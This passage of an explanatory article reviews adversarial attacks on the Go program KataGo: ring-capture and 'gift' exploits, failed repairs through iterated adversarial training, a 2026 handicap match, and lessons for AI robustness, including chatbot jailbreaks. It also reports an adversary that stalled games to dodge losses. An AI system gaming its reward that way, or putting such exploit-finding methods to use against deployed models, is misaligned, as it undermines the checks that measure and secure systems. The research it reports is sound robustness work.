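A stronger test would be to change the numbers in these channels while the network evaluates a ring, and see whether its win estimate becomes correct. Even if it did, that wouldn't show that totals travel around the ring. Haoxing Du, who studied the internals of Leela Zero's policy network, thought it would probably not be hard to roughly understand why the attack works. But a group that had looked into a related liberty-counting problem had made little progress.

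### Why training left the mistake in place

Self-play should correct a bad counting method, but only if the method loses games. If Wu is right that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, fewer than 57,000 of KataGo's 57 million training games would have contained one. Many of those rings would have had enough liberties or eyes to survive anyway, so the wrong method would still have given the right answer.

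Self-play might reinforce the mistake. Both players use the same network, so if it rates a ring as safe, the opposing player probably won't attack the ring. The ring survives, and the network trains on a game in which its evaluation appeared correct.

Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right, though the details might be wrong. He thought the main reason was the combination of convolution and scarce data. Early results from retraining fit the idea that scarce data was part of the problem. Two months after KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of training games from ring positions, the network's judgment of many such positions had changed dramatically. A convolutional network can therefore learn at least some of these cases.

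### Removing the convolutions

Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by replacing the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. The transformer divides the board into patches of two by two points. In every layer, each patch can take in information directly from every other patch, so information doesn't have to travel around a ring one point at a time. FAR AI's article *Beyond the Board* gives this as the reason the researchers thought a transformer might cope better.

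They trained the transformer from scratch, entirely on its own games. Earlier transformer programs for Go had learned from games by people or convolutional programs, and could have picked up their mistakes. The researchers started with a network of four layers, then moved to eight and 16. Each larger network first trained on the smaller ones' games and then on its own. Training took 563 GPU-days in total, about 3.5% of the minimum estimate for KataGo's 2022 network. KataGo starts about 14% of its training games from unusual positions chosen by its developers, but the transformer's training used no such positions.

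The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker with the same amount of search. With 32,768 visits per move, its estimated rating was 3863, just below the human record of 3877. With 65,536 visits it was 3974, which would make it superhuman. Splitting the search across 64 threads, as in the games against professionals, lowered the estimate to 3848.

The researchers then trained the original adversary further against the transformer. The new version beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. It tended to fill most of the board and build small groups inside the ring. This further training took 409 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of what the transformer's own training had taken.

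Even without extra training, the original adversary had won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, despite losing to novices.

The new attack wasn't specific to transformers. As a control, Tseng's team trained a ten-layer convolutional network in a similar way, and it was highly vulnerable to the same adversary. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and didn't become less so as they improved. At the same playing strength, the transformer seemed slightly less vulnerable to the original adversary.

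The researchers concluded that adding a few layers to the 16-layer transformer probably wouldn't help. If it had too few layers to analyse a whole ring, it should have done better on small boards, where rings are shorter. But it was still highly vulnerable on a 13 by 13 board, and with 512 visits it badly misjudged a ring that the researchers had set up on an 11 by 11 board. They didn't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design could help.

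They also concluded that convolution isn't the cause of the weakness. The experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolution, but Wu could still be right about how KataGo's network makes the mistake, since two kinds of network could learn different shortcuts that both fail on rings. Wu had said before the test that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

### A network with both designs

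Convolution may still affect how bad the problem is. *ResTNet* (2024), the first version of the work by Ju's team, reported that transformer designs taken directly from image recognition did no better than AlphaZero's original network. The researchers then mixed the two designs. Their 19 by 19 network has seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks, arranged to process local shapes before combining information from across the board.

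Ju and colleagues compared it with the ten-block convolutional network from their ladder test, using 24 games from the ring attack. Their measure of how likely the attack was to work fell from 70% to 24%. The average squared error in recognising rings fell from 2.58 to 1.07, where zero is perfect.

This is a large improvement, although the mixed network was also somewhat stronger overall. The tests used recorded games from attacks on KataGo, so they don't show how the mixed network would do against an adversary trained to beat it. The transformer lost far more often once it faced such an adversary.

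The convolutional network in this comparison learned only from human games and still did badly on rings, so self-play can't be the only cause. The result is consistent with a shortage of training examples, because human games rarely contain such rings either.

KataGo's developers released transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, says in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that these networks misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results for rings. Testing them on rings would reveal little about the effect of the transformer design alone, because KataGo's training games now deliberately include rings.

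### Scarce data or poor generalisation

Convolution is no longer needed to explain the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge. The researchers also say the problem may lie in deep learning more generally.

People can usually understand rings from an explanation and a few examples. According to Go Magic, Wu thinks networks need to see many more variations. Capturing races differ in how many liberties the groups share, how large their eyes are, whether there is a ko and how many groups are involved. Each kind of race can also involve a ring, and a network that has learned the ordinary version may still fail on the ring version.

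The networks probably misjudge rings both because rings are rare in their training data and because the networks generalise poorly. A network could learn most kinds of ring by brute force if they were common, and might need only a few examples if it generalised as well as a person does.

An experiment could show whether scarce data or poor generalisation is the main problem. Researchers could generate capturing races by computer, work out the winners exactly, and train identical networks on sets in which rings made up none, a thousandth or a tenth of the examples. They would leave some kinds of ring, such as those with a large eye, out of every set and test the networks on them. If the networks that had seen many rings also judged the missing kinds correctly, the main problem would be scarce data. If they judged only the kinds they had seen correctly, it would be poor generalisation. Running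 the same test on convolutional networks and transformers would show how much the design matters.

A test of the role of self-play would keep KataGo's network but give it more varied opponents, including some trained to exploit it. A player replying to lightvector suggested training KataGo on toroidal Go as well, a variant in which opposite edges of the board are joined. Two-headed dragons are reportedly more common there, so self-play might produce more rings without anyone choosing the positions.

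A simpler way to test Wu's counting hypothesis would be to train a network with inputs that give every group's exact number of liberties, instead of stopping at three as KataGo's do. If double counting is the main problem, this network should make far fewer mistakes about rings, even if its training games contain no more of them than before.

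## Attempts to train the weakness away

KataGo's developers began trying to fix the weakness in December 2022, within weeks of the first published wins by the cyclic attack. They used the method they had tried on the Flying Dagger, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. But over the next year and a half, researchers trained new adversaries that beat every repaired network they tested.

### Starting games from rings

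KataGo's developers created a set of positions based on the adversary's games. According to Tseng and colleagues, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from these positions. When Go players online found other rings that KataGo misjudged, the developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The new positions made rings more common in training and probably made the games more instructive. If a game starts with the ring only a few moves from capture, the search can find the capture, and the network then learns from a game in which the ring died.

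Two months into the training, Wu wrote in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that the network's predictions were still improving, though some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others. By May 2023, KataGo won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against the original adversary without using any search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research project's website. The 2022 network had lost every game under the same conditions.

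Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, this time against the May 2023 network. After about 1,155 more GPU-days, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 against KataGo with 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, but now built them near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

### New rings for newer networks

Tseng's team then attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had trained on rings for a full year. They kept training the adversary for several months against new KataGo networks as they came out, so they called it the continuous adversary. It won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

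This adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that the repair left fewer weaknesses, so the adversary had to rely on a narrow one. In one game at 65,536 visits, KataGo had loosely surrounded the adversary's central group by move 98. KataGo's last chance to save the ring was move 210, and the adversary captured the ring on move 217.

The researchers told Wu about the attack, and in February 2024 he added positions from it to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. This repair worked faster than the original one.

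The researchers then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network. They started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and needed only 293 more GPU-days. The new one built longer, larger rings, so they called it the big adversary. It won 75% of games against the network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, about a thousand times the 64 visits they estimate the network needs to be superhuman. They stopped training while its win rate was still rising because training games against KataGo with a lot of search had come to require too much compute.

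| KataGo network | Adversary | Further training of the adversary | Adversary's total cost as a share of KataGo's | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at the most visits tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original | 2,223 GPU-days, from scratch | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 1,155 GPU-days | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 1,098 GPU-days | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
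| May 2024 | Big | 293 GPU-days | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The totals include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the new one started from. They are percentages of Tseng's estimates of KataGo's training compute, which are higher than the minimum that Wang's team used. For comparison, someone who used 100% of that compute could train a program as strong as KataGo and expect to win half the games against it.

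All three repaired networks lost less often than the 2022 network had. But from one repaired network to the next, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% and then 75%, while the extra training it needed fell. KataGo didn't necessarily get worse at handling rings, because the later adversaries started with more experience and the researchers had improved their training settings.

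The big adversary also beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous adversary, which had trained against that network. So KataGo already had this weakness before the February repair, and the continuous adversary had learned to exploit a different one.

### The gift attack

The researchers found the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, in a separate attempt to beat the December 2023 network. They started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet consistently use rings, hoping that more training would produce a new attack. After another 1,697 GPU-days, it won 91% of games at 512 visits. In total, its training used 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

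Partway through training, the adversary began dragging games out with long ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit. The researchers worried that it was stalling in positions where it was ahead on the board but would lose if play continued. When they began counting these games as losses, the share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero when they made the penalty larger than for any normal loss.

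In the winning attack, KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. Suppose three points lie in a row, with a stone of KataGo's, as White, on the middle point and the other two empty. Black stones occupy all the other points next to the left and middle points, and white stones occupy all the other points next to the right point. Black's group needs an eye here to live.

1. White plays on the left point. The two white stones now have one liberty, the right point.
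2. Black plays there and captures both stones.
3. White would like to play on the middle point and capture Black's new stone. But that would again leave one white stone in the middle with both other points empty, exactly as before step 1, so superko forbids it.
4. Unless White can make a threat elsewhere that Black must answer, Black plays on the middle point. The left point is now an eye, and Black's group lives.

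If White could have recaptured in step 3, Black would have gained nothing. If White had never played on the left point, Black's group would have stayed dead.

*Positional adversarial training* follows a real game in which KataGo was White. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24, and the adversary later played into its territory with stones that should have died. KataGo first offered two stones on move 206, when losing them would still have been harmless. On move 263, the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so it needed only one more. KataGo offered the stones again on move 344, the adversary captured them on move 345, and by move 347 its group had two eyes. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side on move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

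KataGo's network takes the superko rule as an input, but Wu found that changing the rule did not change its predictions in these positions. He thinks the network learned to ignore the rule because the exact version of superko matters in fewer than 0.1% of positions. The same shape also comes up in ordinary games through a different order of moves, where the gift is harmless. The network probably learned that the shape is safe and applied this to the rare case where it isn't.

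Another input marks the moves that superko currently forbids. But the recapture becomes illegal only after Black has taken the two stones, so the mark appears too late to help the network avoid giving them away.

Wu's explanation accounts for why KataGo rates the gift as harmless, but not for why it plays the move. Tseng's team point out that the move wouldn't help KataGo even without superko. Perhaps KataGo is so far ahead that it rates many pointless moves about as highly as useful ones.

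The mistake becomes clear within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than it does a misjudged ring. More training also fixed it. After Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, the gift adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The adversary had also done poorly against other KataGo networks, but Wu found that older ones misjudged the same positions. So the weakness was probably not new, and the adversary had specialised in inducing the mistake in one network.

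### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had been repairing attacks as people found them. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed this up with a method called iterated adversarial training. They started with the 2022 network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

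During the defence stage, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, which was meant to preserve its normal strength. It learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so about 90% of the training data came from self-play. In preliminary tests, lowering the self-play share to 80% or less often made KataGo much weaker, while raising it to 95% or more slowed its progress against the adversary.

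KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100%, and it still lost often with little or no search. It kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds.

Every new adversary again captured rings, but with a different arrangement. In the first round, the adversary put a small living group inside the ring and led KataGo to make an eye. In the second, the inside group was very large. Some later adversaries first claimed an area of their own and let KataGo invade it. The invasion cut off a group at the edge and formed the ring around that group. Others used kos inside the ring, and the last one used a small diamond of stones. A person who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

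The last adversary beat the final KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its total training compute was 26% of the final KataGo's, counting all the earlier adversaries on both sides. The ninth attack alone took 1,005 GPU-days.

That adversary had trained over the same nine rounds as KataGo. To see how an adversary would do without that training, the researchers trained another from the same early version they had used for the gift attack. It never played the intermediate KataGo networks, yet it won 81% of games against the final one at 512 visits. Its total training took 1,401 GPU-days, just under 5% of KataGo's.

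The researchers named the atari adversary after the Go term for a group with one liberty left, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state. It also leads KataGo to build a ring that includes bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. If the opponent plays in the gap, the owner plays beside that stone and the pairs stay connected, so the shape is normally very reliable. At the end of the attack, the adversary threatens to split one of the joints. KataGo connects it, which fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones in atari around it.

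The repair did help KataGo when it searched more. At 4,096 visits, the atari adversary won only 4% of games. A second new adversary, whose training started from the final version of the original adversary, won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It often began by passing several times, which apparently didn't hurt its chances.

It is unclear whether either newcomer would have succeeded at higher settings with more training. The original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a plan that worked against a lot of search. The ninth-round adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so there was certainly a weakness at that level that the newcomers had not found.

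### Cheap repairs, new attacks

Across all nine rounds, training KataGo to resist the attacks took 282 GPU-days, while finding the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the next attack took 1,195.

Repairing KataGo against a frozen adversary takes little training because the adversary plays much the same way every game. KataGo meets thousands of similar rings and only has to learn to judge those correctly. It can already count liberties and fight capturing races in other positions, and it starts with an enormous advantage because its opponent plays badly everywhere else. The adversary's task is harder, since it must find a new type of ring that KataGo misjudges and then steer whole games towards it.

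The results suggest that the repair taught KataGo something much narrower than a general rule, such as counting each liberty once. A general rule would also protect it against new attacks. Wu has noted that rings vary in as many ways as other capturing races. Even ten features with two options each, such as whether the group inside is alive, would give 1,024 combinations.

A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* had predicted a less hopeful pattern. KataGo might learn to guard against rings in the top left corner, the adversary would switch to another corner, and KataGo would forget the first lesson while learning the next. This cycle would repeat forever. The adversaries did keep changing their rings, but KataGo did not forget the earlier ones. Its training data still included games from every previous round, which probably helped. Its gains therefore accumulated, even if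 slowly.

### The cost in ordinary strength

The heavier training made KataGo weaker at normal Go. With both using 4,096 visits, the 2022 network won 66% of games against the version that had gone through nine rounds of repair, a difference of about 115 Elo points. According to an estimate on KataGo's training site, doubling the program's speed adds roughly 150 to 250 points, so a user could make up the loss with less than twice the computing time.

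Some of the loss may have been unrelated to rings. To simplify the experiment, the researchers turned off several features of KataGo's normal training, including handicap games and variations in komi, and used only one set of rules.

KataGo's developers have been more cautious. Tseng's team say they were more willing than Wu to give up some ordinary strength for resistance to attacks. Most people use KataGo to study normal games, in which a large ring in danger almost never appears. For them, better judgment of rings might not be worth even a small loss of strength everywhere. KataGo's main networks have kept getting stronger with a few tenths of a percent of their games starting from special ring positions, so training at that level doesn't seem to have weakened them much.

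### Whether the list of rings has an end

Tseng's team think their results suggest that attackers have the advantage, because an attacker only needs to find one weakness that KataGo's developers missed. Each attack took a small fraction of KataGo's training compute, and training on some rings did not protect it against others.

Soon after the cyclic attack, a post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, apparently by Wu, made a more hopeful argument. Image-recognition networks can learn to resist one pattern of noise and remain just as vulnerable to a slightly different one. But the attacks on KataGo had so far fallen into a few categories that people could understand, such as early passing and rings. A network might learn to handle these one at a time until no obvious weakness was left. It wouldn't have to judge every position perfectly, because once it had roughly learned the idea, the search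 could make up for the remaining errors.

Wu's later comments on the variety of rings suggest that this would take much longer. A person may see rings as one category, but KataGo seems to need separate training on many kinds of them. Wu also warned against reading too much into the particular ring an adversary uses. Once an adversary finds one that works, it faces little pressure to find others, so the few published attacks probably cover only a small part of what KataGo gets wrong.

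Tseng and colleagues also think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. They mainly disagree that a few more rounds of the current method would be enough, and the results support them. After nine rounds and 5,114 GPU-days of attacks, a new attacker still won most of its games at 512 visits.

The gift attack counts slightly against the hopeful view, because it added a new category in 2024. But one repair completely stopped the gift adversary at the setting where it had worked best, and nobody has published a new version that beats the repaired network.

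If there are only so many kinds of ring to defend against, each new attack should eventually become harder to find. The published experiments don't show this clearly. The big adversary needed less extra training than its predecessors, and the amount needed in the nine-round experiment rose and fell with no obvious pattern. Researchers could test the idea by giving several new adversaries the same amount of training against each successive version of KataGo and counting how many succeed. The test needs several because a single adversary may get stuck, as Tseng's team think happened in rounds five, six and eight.

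### Other possible remedies

Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less compute, since attacks took most of the compute in their experiment. One approach is latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the network's internal activations and train it to give good answers anyway. This avoids searching for a whole game that would cause the same disturbance. But researchers would still have to show that the disturbances resemble the errors that real rings cause.

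They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with methods that give a program more varied opponents. One method, PSRO (policy-space response oracles), builds a collection of strategies by repeatedly training a new one to beat a mixture of the old ones. If a cyclic attack entered the collection, later strategies would be trained against it. Another method, DeepNash, aims more directly for an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. It learned to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and far more possible games than Go. Neither method has yet produced a Go program that resists cyclic attacks, and training a whole collection of strong players would probably be very expensive.

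A company that runs a Go program on its own servers could also keep updating it, so that an attacker never gets to practise for long against the same version. This wouldn't protect KataGo, because anyone can download a copy and practise against it indefinitely.

### The networks of 2025 and 2026

Even in May 2024, Tseng's team did not test KataGo's strongest network, which was of a larger type that the developers had just begun releasing. The researchers would have needed to update their own software to run it, so they chose the strongest network of the older, smaller type.

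KataGo's October 2025 release fixed bugs and added an experimental way to store evaluations during a search. In March and April 2026, the contributor hzy and the company ZhiziGo provided two strong networks, and KataGo began using the larger one for self-play. The March network was trained mostly on KataGo's public training games, so its training data probably included many of the same ring positions that earlier networks were trained on.

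KataGo's release notes from May 2026 describe experimental code for training transformer networks, but the playing program could not yet use them. By the summer, the developers had added support for them to the program and released several, which they consider generally much stronger than earlier networks given the same amount of computing. AI Sensei switched its servers to the strongest one within about a week. By late August, the downloads for KaTrain, a program for studying games with KataGo, included KataGo 1.18.1.

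Transformers alone are unlikely to solve the problem, since the earlier transformer program also lost to ring attacks. The new networks might do better because they are stronger and KataGo's training includes ring positions, but KataGo's internal ratings can't show whether they do.

No published study appears to have tested a 2025 or 2026 network against a newly trained adversary. The most recent published test used the May 2024 network, which lost 56% of its games at 65,536 visits. Researchers still use that network to evaluate positions. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (October 2026) used it to classify 200,000 positions from strong players' games as winning or losing. Large rings in danger are so rare in such games that they would hardly affect the results.

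## Whether a program that amateurs can beat is still superhuman

After Kellin Pelrine beat a customised KataGo in 14 of 15 games, people began arguing about whether any Go program could still be called "superhuman". They disagreed about what the word means and whether the human players deserved credit for the wins. In July 2026, a match between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, gave a separate measure of the gap between program and human in ordinary play.

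### The case against the word

The 2023 LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* argued that a superhuman program should beat people, but people who knew the ring attack were beating the strongest programs. The original poster argued that players win by knowing things their opponents don't. The source of that knowledge may matter for the health of the game, but "it's the match score that matters most here".

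The original poster first wrote in the post's title that Go had been "un-solved", and several readers objected. A game is solved when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go or chess. The poster meant the word in a looser sense, in which people call chess solved because programs play it so much better than any human. The new title made the same claim without the word.

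One reader asked whether Pelrine had faced a weakened KataGo, since the program used 100,000 visits per move against him and ten million in some games against the adversary. Someone replied that KataGo was still strongly superhuman at 100,000 visits "unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness".

### Who deserves the credit

A commenter called the post's framing misleading because a computer had found the strategy with a large budget, and people were only carrying it out.

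The original poster answered with the comparison to chess preparation mentioned earlier, and added that if a player got a winning line against Magnus Carlsen from a friend, or from a book Carlsen hadn't read, nobody would say that the friend or the book had beaten Carlsen.

The commenter replied that no chess player can question a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times, and that with that much access it would be "pretty borderline" whether the person was the one beating him. The original poster partly agreed, saying that if a computer discovered that two silly opening moves would give Carlsen a stroke and make him play at random, playing them wouldn't count as beating him. But that is because the trick takes no skill, however the player learned of it. The ring attack does take skill, as Pelrine's games showed.

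KataGo was also frozen, so it couldn't learn from its losses, whereas a person who falls for a trick can work out what happened and avoid it next time. Another commenter expected that Carlsen would already have an answer to any known refutation of an opening he still played, and might be saving it for an important game. This difference is a fair objection to comparing KataGo with a person, but it doesn't make the program safer to rely on, because people use frozen copies of KataGo, and the retrained networks of 2023 and 2024 also lost to new attacks.

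The chess comparison also fails in a way that counts against KataGo. The original poster expected a computer to find flaws in Carlsen's play that only another top grandmaster could exploit, but the program that beats KataGo loses to novices. Nobody has trained an adversary against a frozen copy of a top professional, so people might have such flaws too. Still, it would be very unusual for a professional not to notice the capture of a sixty-stone group.

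### A match with two handicap stones

Shin, the human player in the 2026 match, was far better than Pelrine at ordinary Go. Hankyung, a South Korean media group, organised the match for the tenth anniversary of Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo. Lee and the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, had both played even games, but Shin took Black with two handicap stones.

Shin chose a two-stone handicap. According to the South Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, he said that beating a program in an even game was now impossible. He thought three stones would give him the advantage and two would be worth a try. He was to receive 50 million won per game, 50 million more for each win, and a car if he won at least two of the three games.

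Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had no overall limit but had to play each move within 20 seconds. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, adds that KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. A player could resign only when at least 30 points behind on the board or after losing a large group.

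These conditions favoured Shin, but KataGo was still superhuman. Four such cards should run at least thousands of visits in 20 seconds, and researchers estimated that KataGo's 2024 network needed about 64 visits to be superhuman. Faster hardware would probably have made KataGo somewhat stronger.

Few people expected Shin to win the match. He said that in training he had never beaten a program with two stones and had a chance only with three. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo as saying that KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten professionals in earlier two-stone games. It also cites the Yonhap news agency's summary of opinion before the match, that even one win would be a success.

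### The three games

| Game | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 17 | KataGo won by resignation |
| 2 | July 19 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | July 21 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

KataGo surprised Shin on the third move of the first game. He said afterwards that everything he had prepared had become useless and he had even wanted to ask for a restart. He played carefully and avoided fights, but KataGo gradually reduced his lead. On move 90 he made a small mistake, which KataGo exploited at once. Shin then had to try to kill a white group in the centre, and failed. Later he could save only one of two large groups of his own. He resigned after 245 moves, according to 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*.

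The two stones gave Shin a lead of about 17 points at the start. He hoped to still be about 13 points ahead in the middle of the game, which he thought would be enough to hold on until the endgame. In the second game he made this easier by choosing the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner opening that had once been a blind spot for programs. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that he wanted a long standard sequence to settle as much of the board as possible early.

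A made-up example shows why a smaller board helps. Suppose KataGo gains an average of 0.08 points per move. Over 240 moves, it gains about 19 points and overcomes a 17-point lead. If the first 50 moves instead follow a sequence that is even for both sides, KataGo gains only about 15 points over the remaining 190 and loses by about two.

Avoiding fights helps for a similar reason. The weaker player can lose twenty points through a single mistake in a complicated fight, but usually loses only a point or two in a quiet exchange. Shin couldn't avoid every fight, though. KataGo attacked in the middle of the second game, and he thought for a while that he was going to lose. He found the right replies, played the endgame accurately and won after nearly five hours. The reports give the game's length as either 290 or 299 moves.

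In the third game, KataGo dropped the opening pattern it had used in the first two. Both sides mostly took territory without a major fight. Shin attacked on move 80, built a strong position from the top of the board to the centre, and turned it into territory. He then played safely and kept recounting the score until the game ended on move 221. In 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), he said that he had played his own Go rather than imitating AI and would like to try a harder match next time.

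### No sign of a ring

None of the match reports describes Shin building or capturing a ring, and the published conditions do not mention a ban on the attack. One forum commentator wrote that, as far as they could tell, Shin did not win by using such an exploit.

The scores also suggest that Shin did not win with a ring attack. He started some 17 points ahead and won by 4.5 and 11.5, losing ground in both games. Capturing a ring of forty stones shifts the score by about 80 points, so a successful attack would almost certainly have greatly increased his lead. The Flying Dagger opening may have lost KataGo a point or two, but it was reportedly meant to shrink the board, and KataGo had trained on it for years.

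It's unclear whether Shin considered the ring attack. He may have thought it too risky against a newer network, or wanted to win with ordinary Go.

羊城晚报 notes that human players are at a psychological disadvantage against programs. When a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent tends to assume that it has already calculated the outcome. That is usually right, so avoiding the fight is sensible. A ring is the exception, because KataGo may be leaving it undefended after misevaluating it, and a player who trusts that evaluation will pass up a winning attack.

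### What the headlines left out

The headline of PC Gamer's September 2026 article, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention the handicap. According to its opening, Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo on July 21, but he had already won the second game on July 19, and Pelrine had beaten KataGo years earlier without a handicap. In an online discussion, CobraCommander quoted a news article's sentence about the two stones, and another reader replied that the headline had made them assume the games were even.

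Some South Korean headlines had the same problem. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) and *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) are both about Shin surpassing AI, and neither mentions the stones.

천 (2026) reports in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though he received a two-stone handicap.

### Three claims in one word

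"Superhuman" can mean at least three things in this debate, and the evidence for them differs.

The most modest claim is that KataGo plays better than people on average, across the opponents and positions it normally faces. Nobody in the debate seriously disputes this.

A stronger claim is that KataGo would beat the best professionals in a series of even games if they played ordinary Go. The evidence is good but indirect. It includes the rating estimates in the first section, Shin's own view that he couldn't win an even game, and the match itself. Shin lost about 13 points of his starting lead in the second game and about 6 in the third. If he had lost that many points in even games, KataGo would have won both. The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because a player with a lead often gives up a few points for safety. But Shin's best game of the match still suggests that KataGo was the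 stronger player.

The match is weaker evidence about the exact size of the gap, because two wins in three games are statistically compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Shin won no games in training, which suggests that two stones may normally be too few, though he may have trained under faster time limits. The result does show that the best human player, given plenty of time, can sometimes beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap. That would be surprising if the gap were as large as some people had assumed.

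The strongest claim, that KataGo is safe against an opponent looking for its flaws, is false for the 2022 network and for every repaired network that researchers have attacked with a newly trained adversary. The networks of 2025 and 2026 may be safer, but Shin's match doesn't test this, because he doesn't seem to have looked for a ring.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, and the researchers who attacked it broadly agree that strong Go programs are usually, but not always, superhuman. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, first published in July 2024, Wu called them "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, said he had wrestled with the question and that they had started saying "typically superhuman".

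Either phrase is better than the 2023 post's title, which is true only if a superhuman program has to beat every human strategy. By that standard, a program that lost to a single trick would not be superhuman, however well it played otherwise. But "superhuman" without a qualifier is misleading too, because many people take it to mean that no human can win.

### From Go to other AI systems

The researchers attacked KataGo partly to learn about other AI systems. Gleave told Scientific American that the main lesson was how hard such weaknesses are to remove. He argued that if researchers can't remove them in a domain as simple as Go, they are unlikely to soon fix jailbreaks in ChatGPT, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give harmful information it was trained to withhold.

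Go looks like a favourable case for the defender. The rules are simple, and every game has a clear result. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, while a chatbot's users can type anything, and people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. KataGo's developers can also generate as many training games as their computing power allows. Self-play gives KataGo an opponent that always plays to win, which should expose many of its mistakes.

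Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, said in the same article that the 2024 results were some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models behave reliably as intended. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois was less sure what the results implied about AI surpassing people in general. He thought the most important lesson was that researchers do not fully understand the systems they build.

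The LessWrong post drew a different inference, about the concepts that AI systems learn. Its original poster had improved at Go largely by getting better at recognising liberties and living and dead groups, and had been certain that a program as strong as AlphaGo would learn these concepts properly. Some AI safety researchers hope that certain concepts are so natural that any capable learner will arrive at them, an idea they call the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is true, people should find it easier to understand what AI systems have learned. KataGo seemed to have learned an approximation of liberties that fails when stones form a ring, and the original poster counted this as evidence against the hypothesis.

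Wu replied that the correct way to count liberties and the way that fails on rings are both simple, but the faulty one needs less memory. The two rarely give different results in ordinary games, so a network can easily learn the wrong one. On this view, how natural a concept is depends partly on the learner and its training data. Another reader had the opposite intuition to the original poster's and saw the adversary's play as a further round of natural abstraction, applied to the errors in KataGo's own concepts.

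In 2023, the original poster thought KataGo's concepts might have one or two bugs that more training could fix, or a huge number of errors, so that there would always be another exploit to find. The failed repairs since then fit the second possibility better, though they don't show that the supply of exploits is endless. A more optimistic commenter saw the research as a way to find and remove weaknesses before they matter, but so far the repairs have stopped known attacks without preventing new ones.

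These results may not extend to chatbots. KataGo's largest networks take up less than a gigabyte, far less than the leading language models. A much larger network might learn more general concepts, and the published ring attacks don't test this. The attacks also mostly target programs trained in one way. KataGo learns almost entirely from games against itself, whereas language models learn first from a wide variety of human writing. The convolutional network that learned only from human games misjudged rings too, but it was also small.

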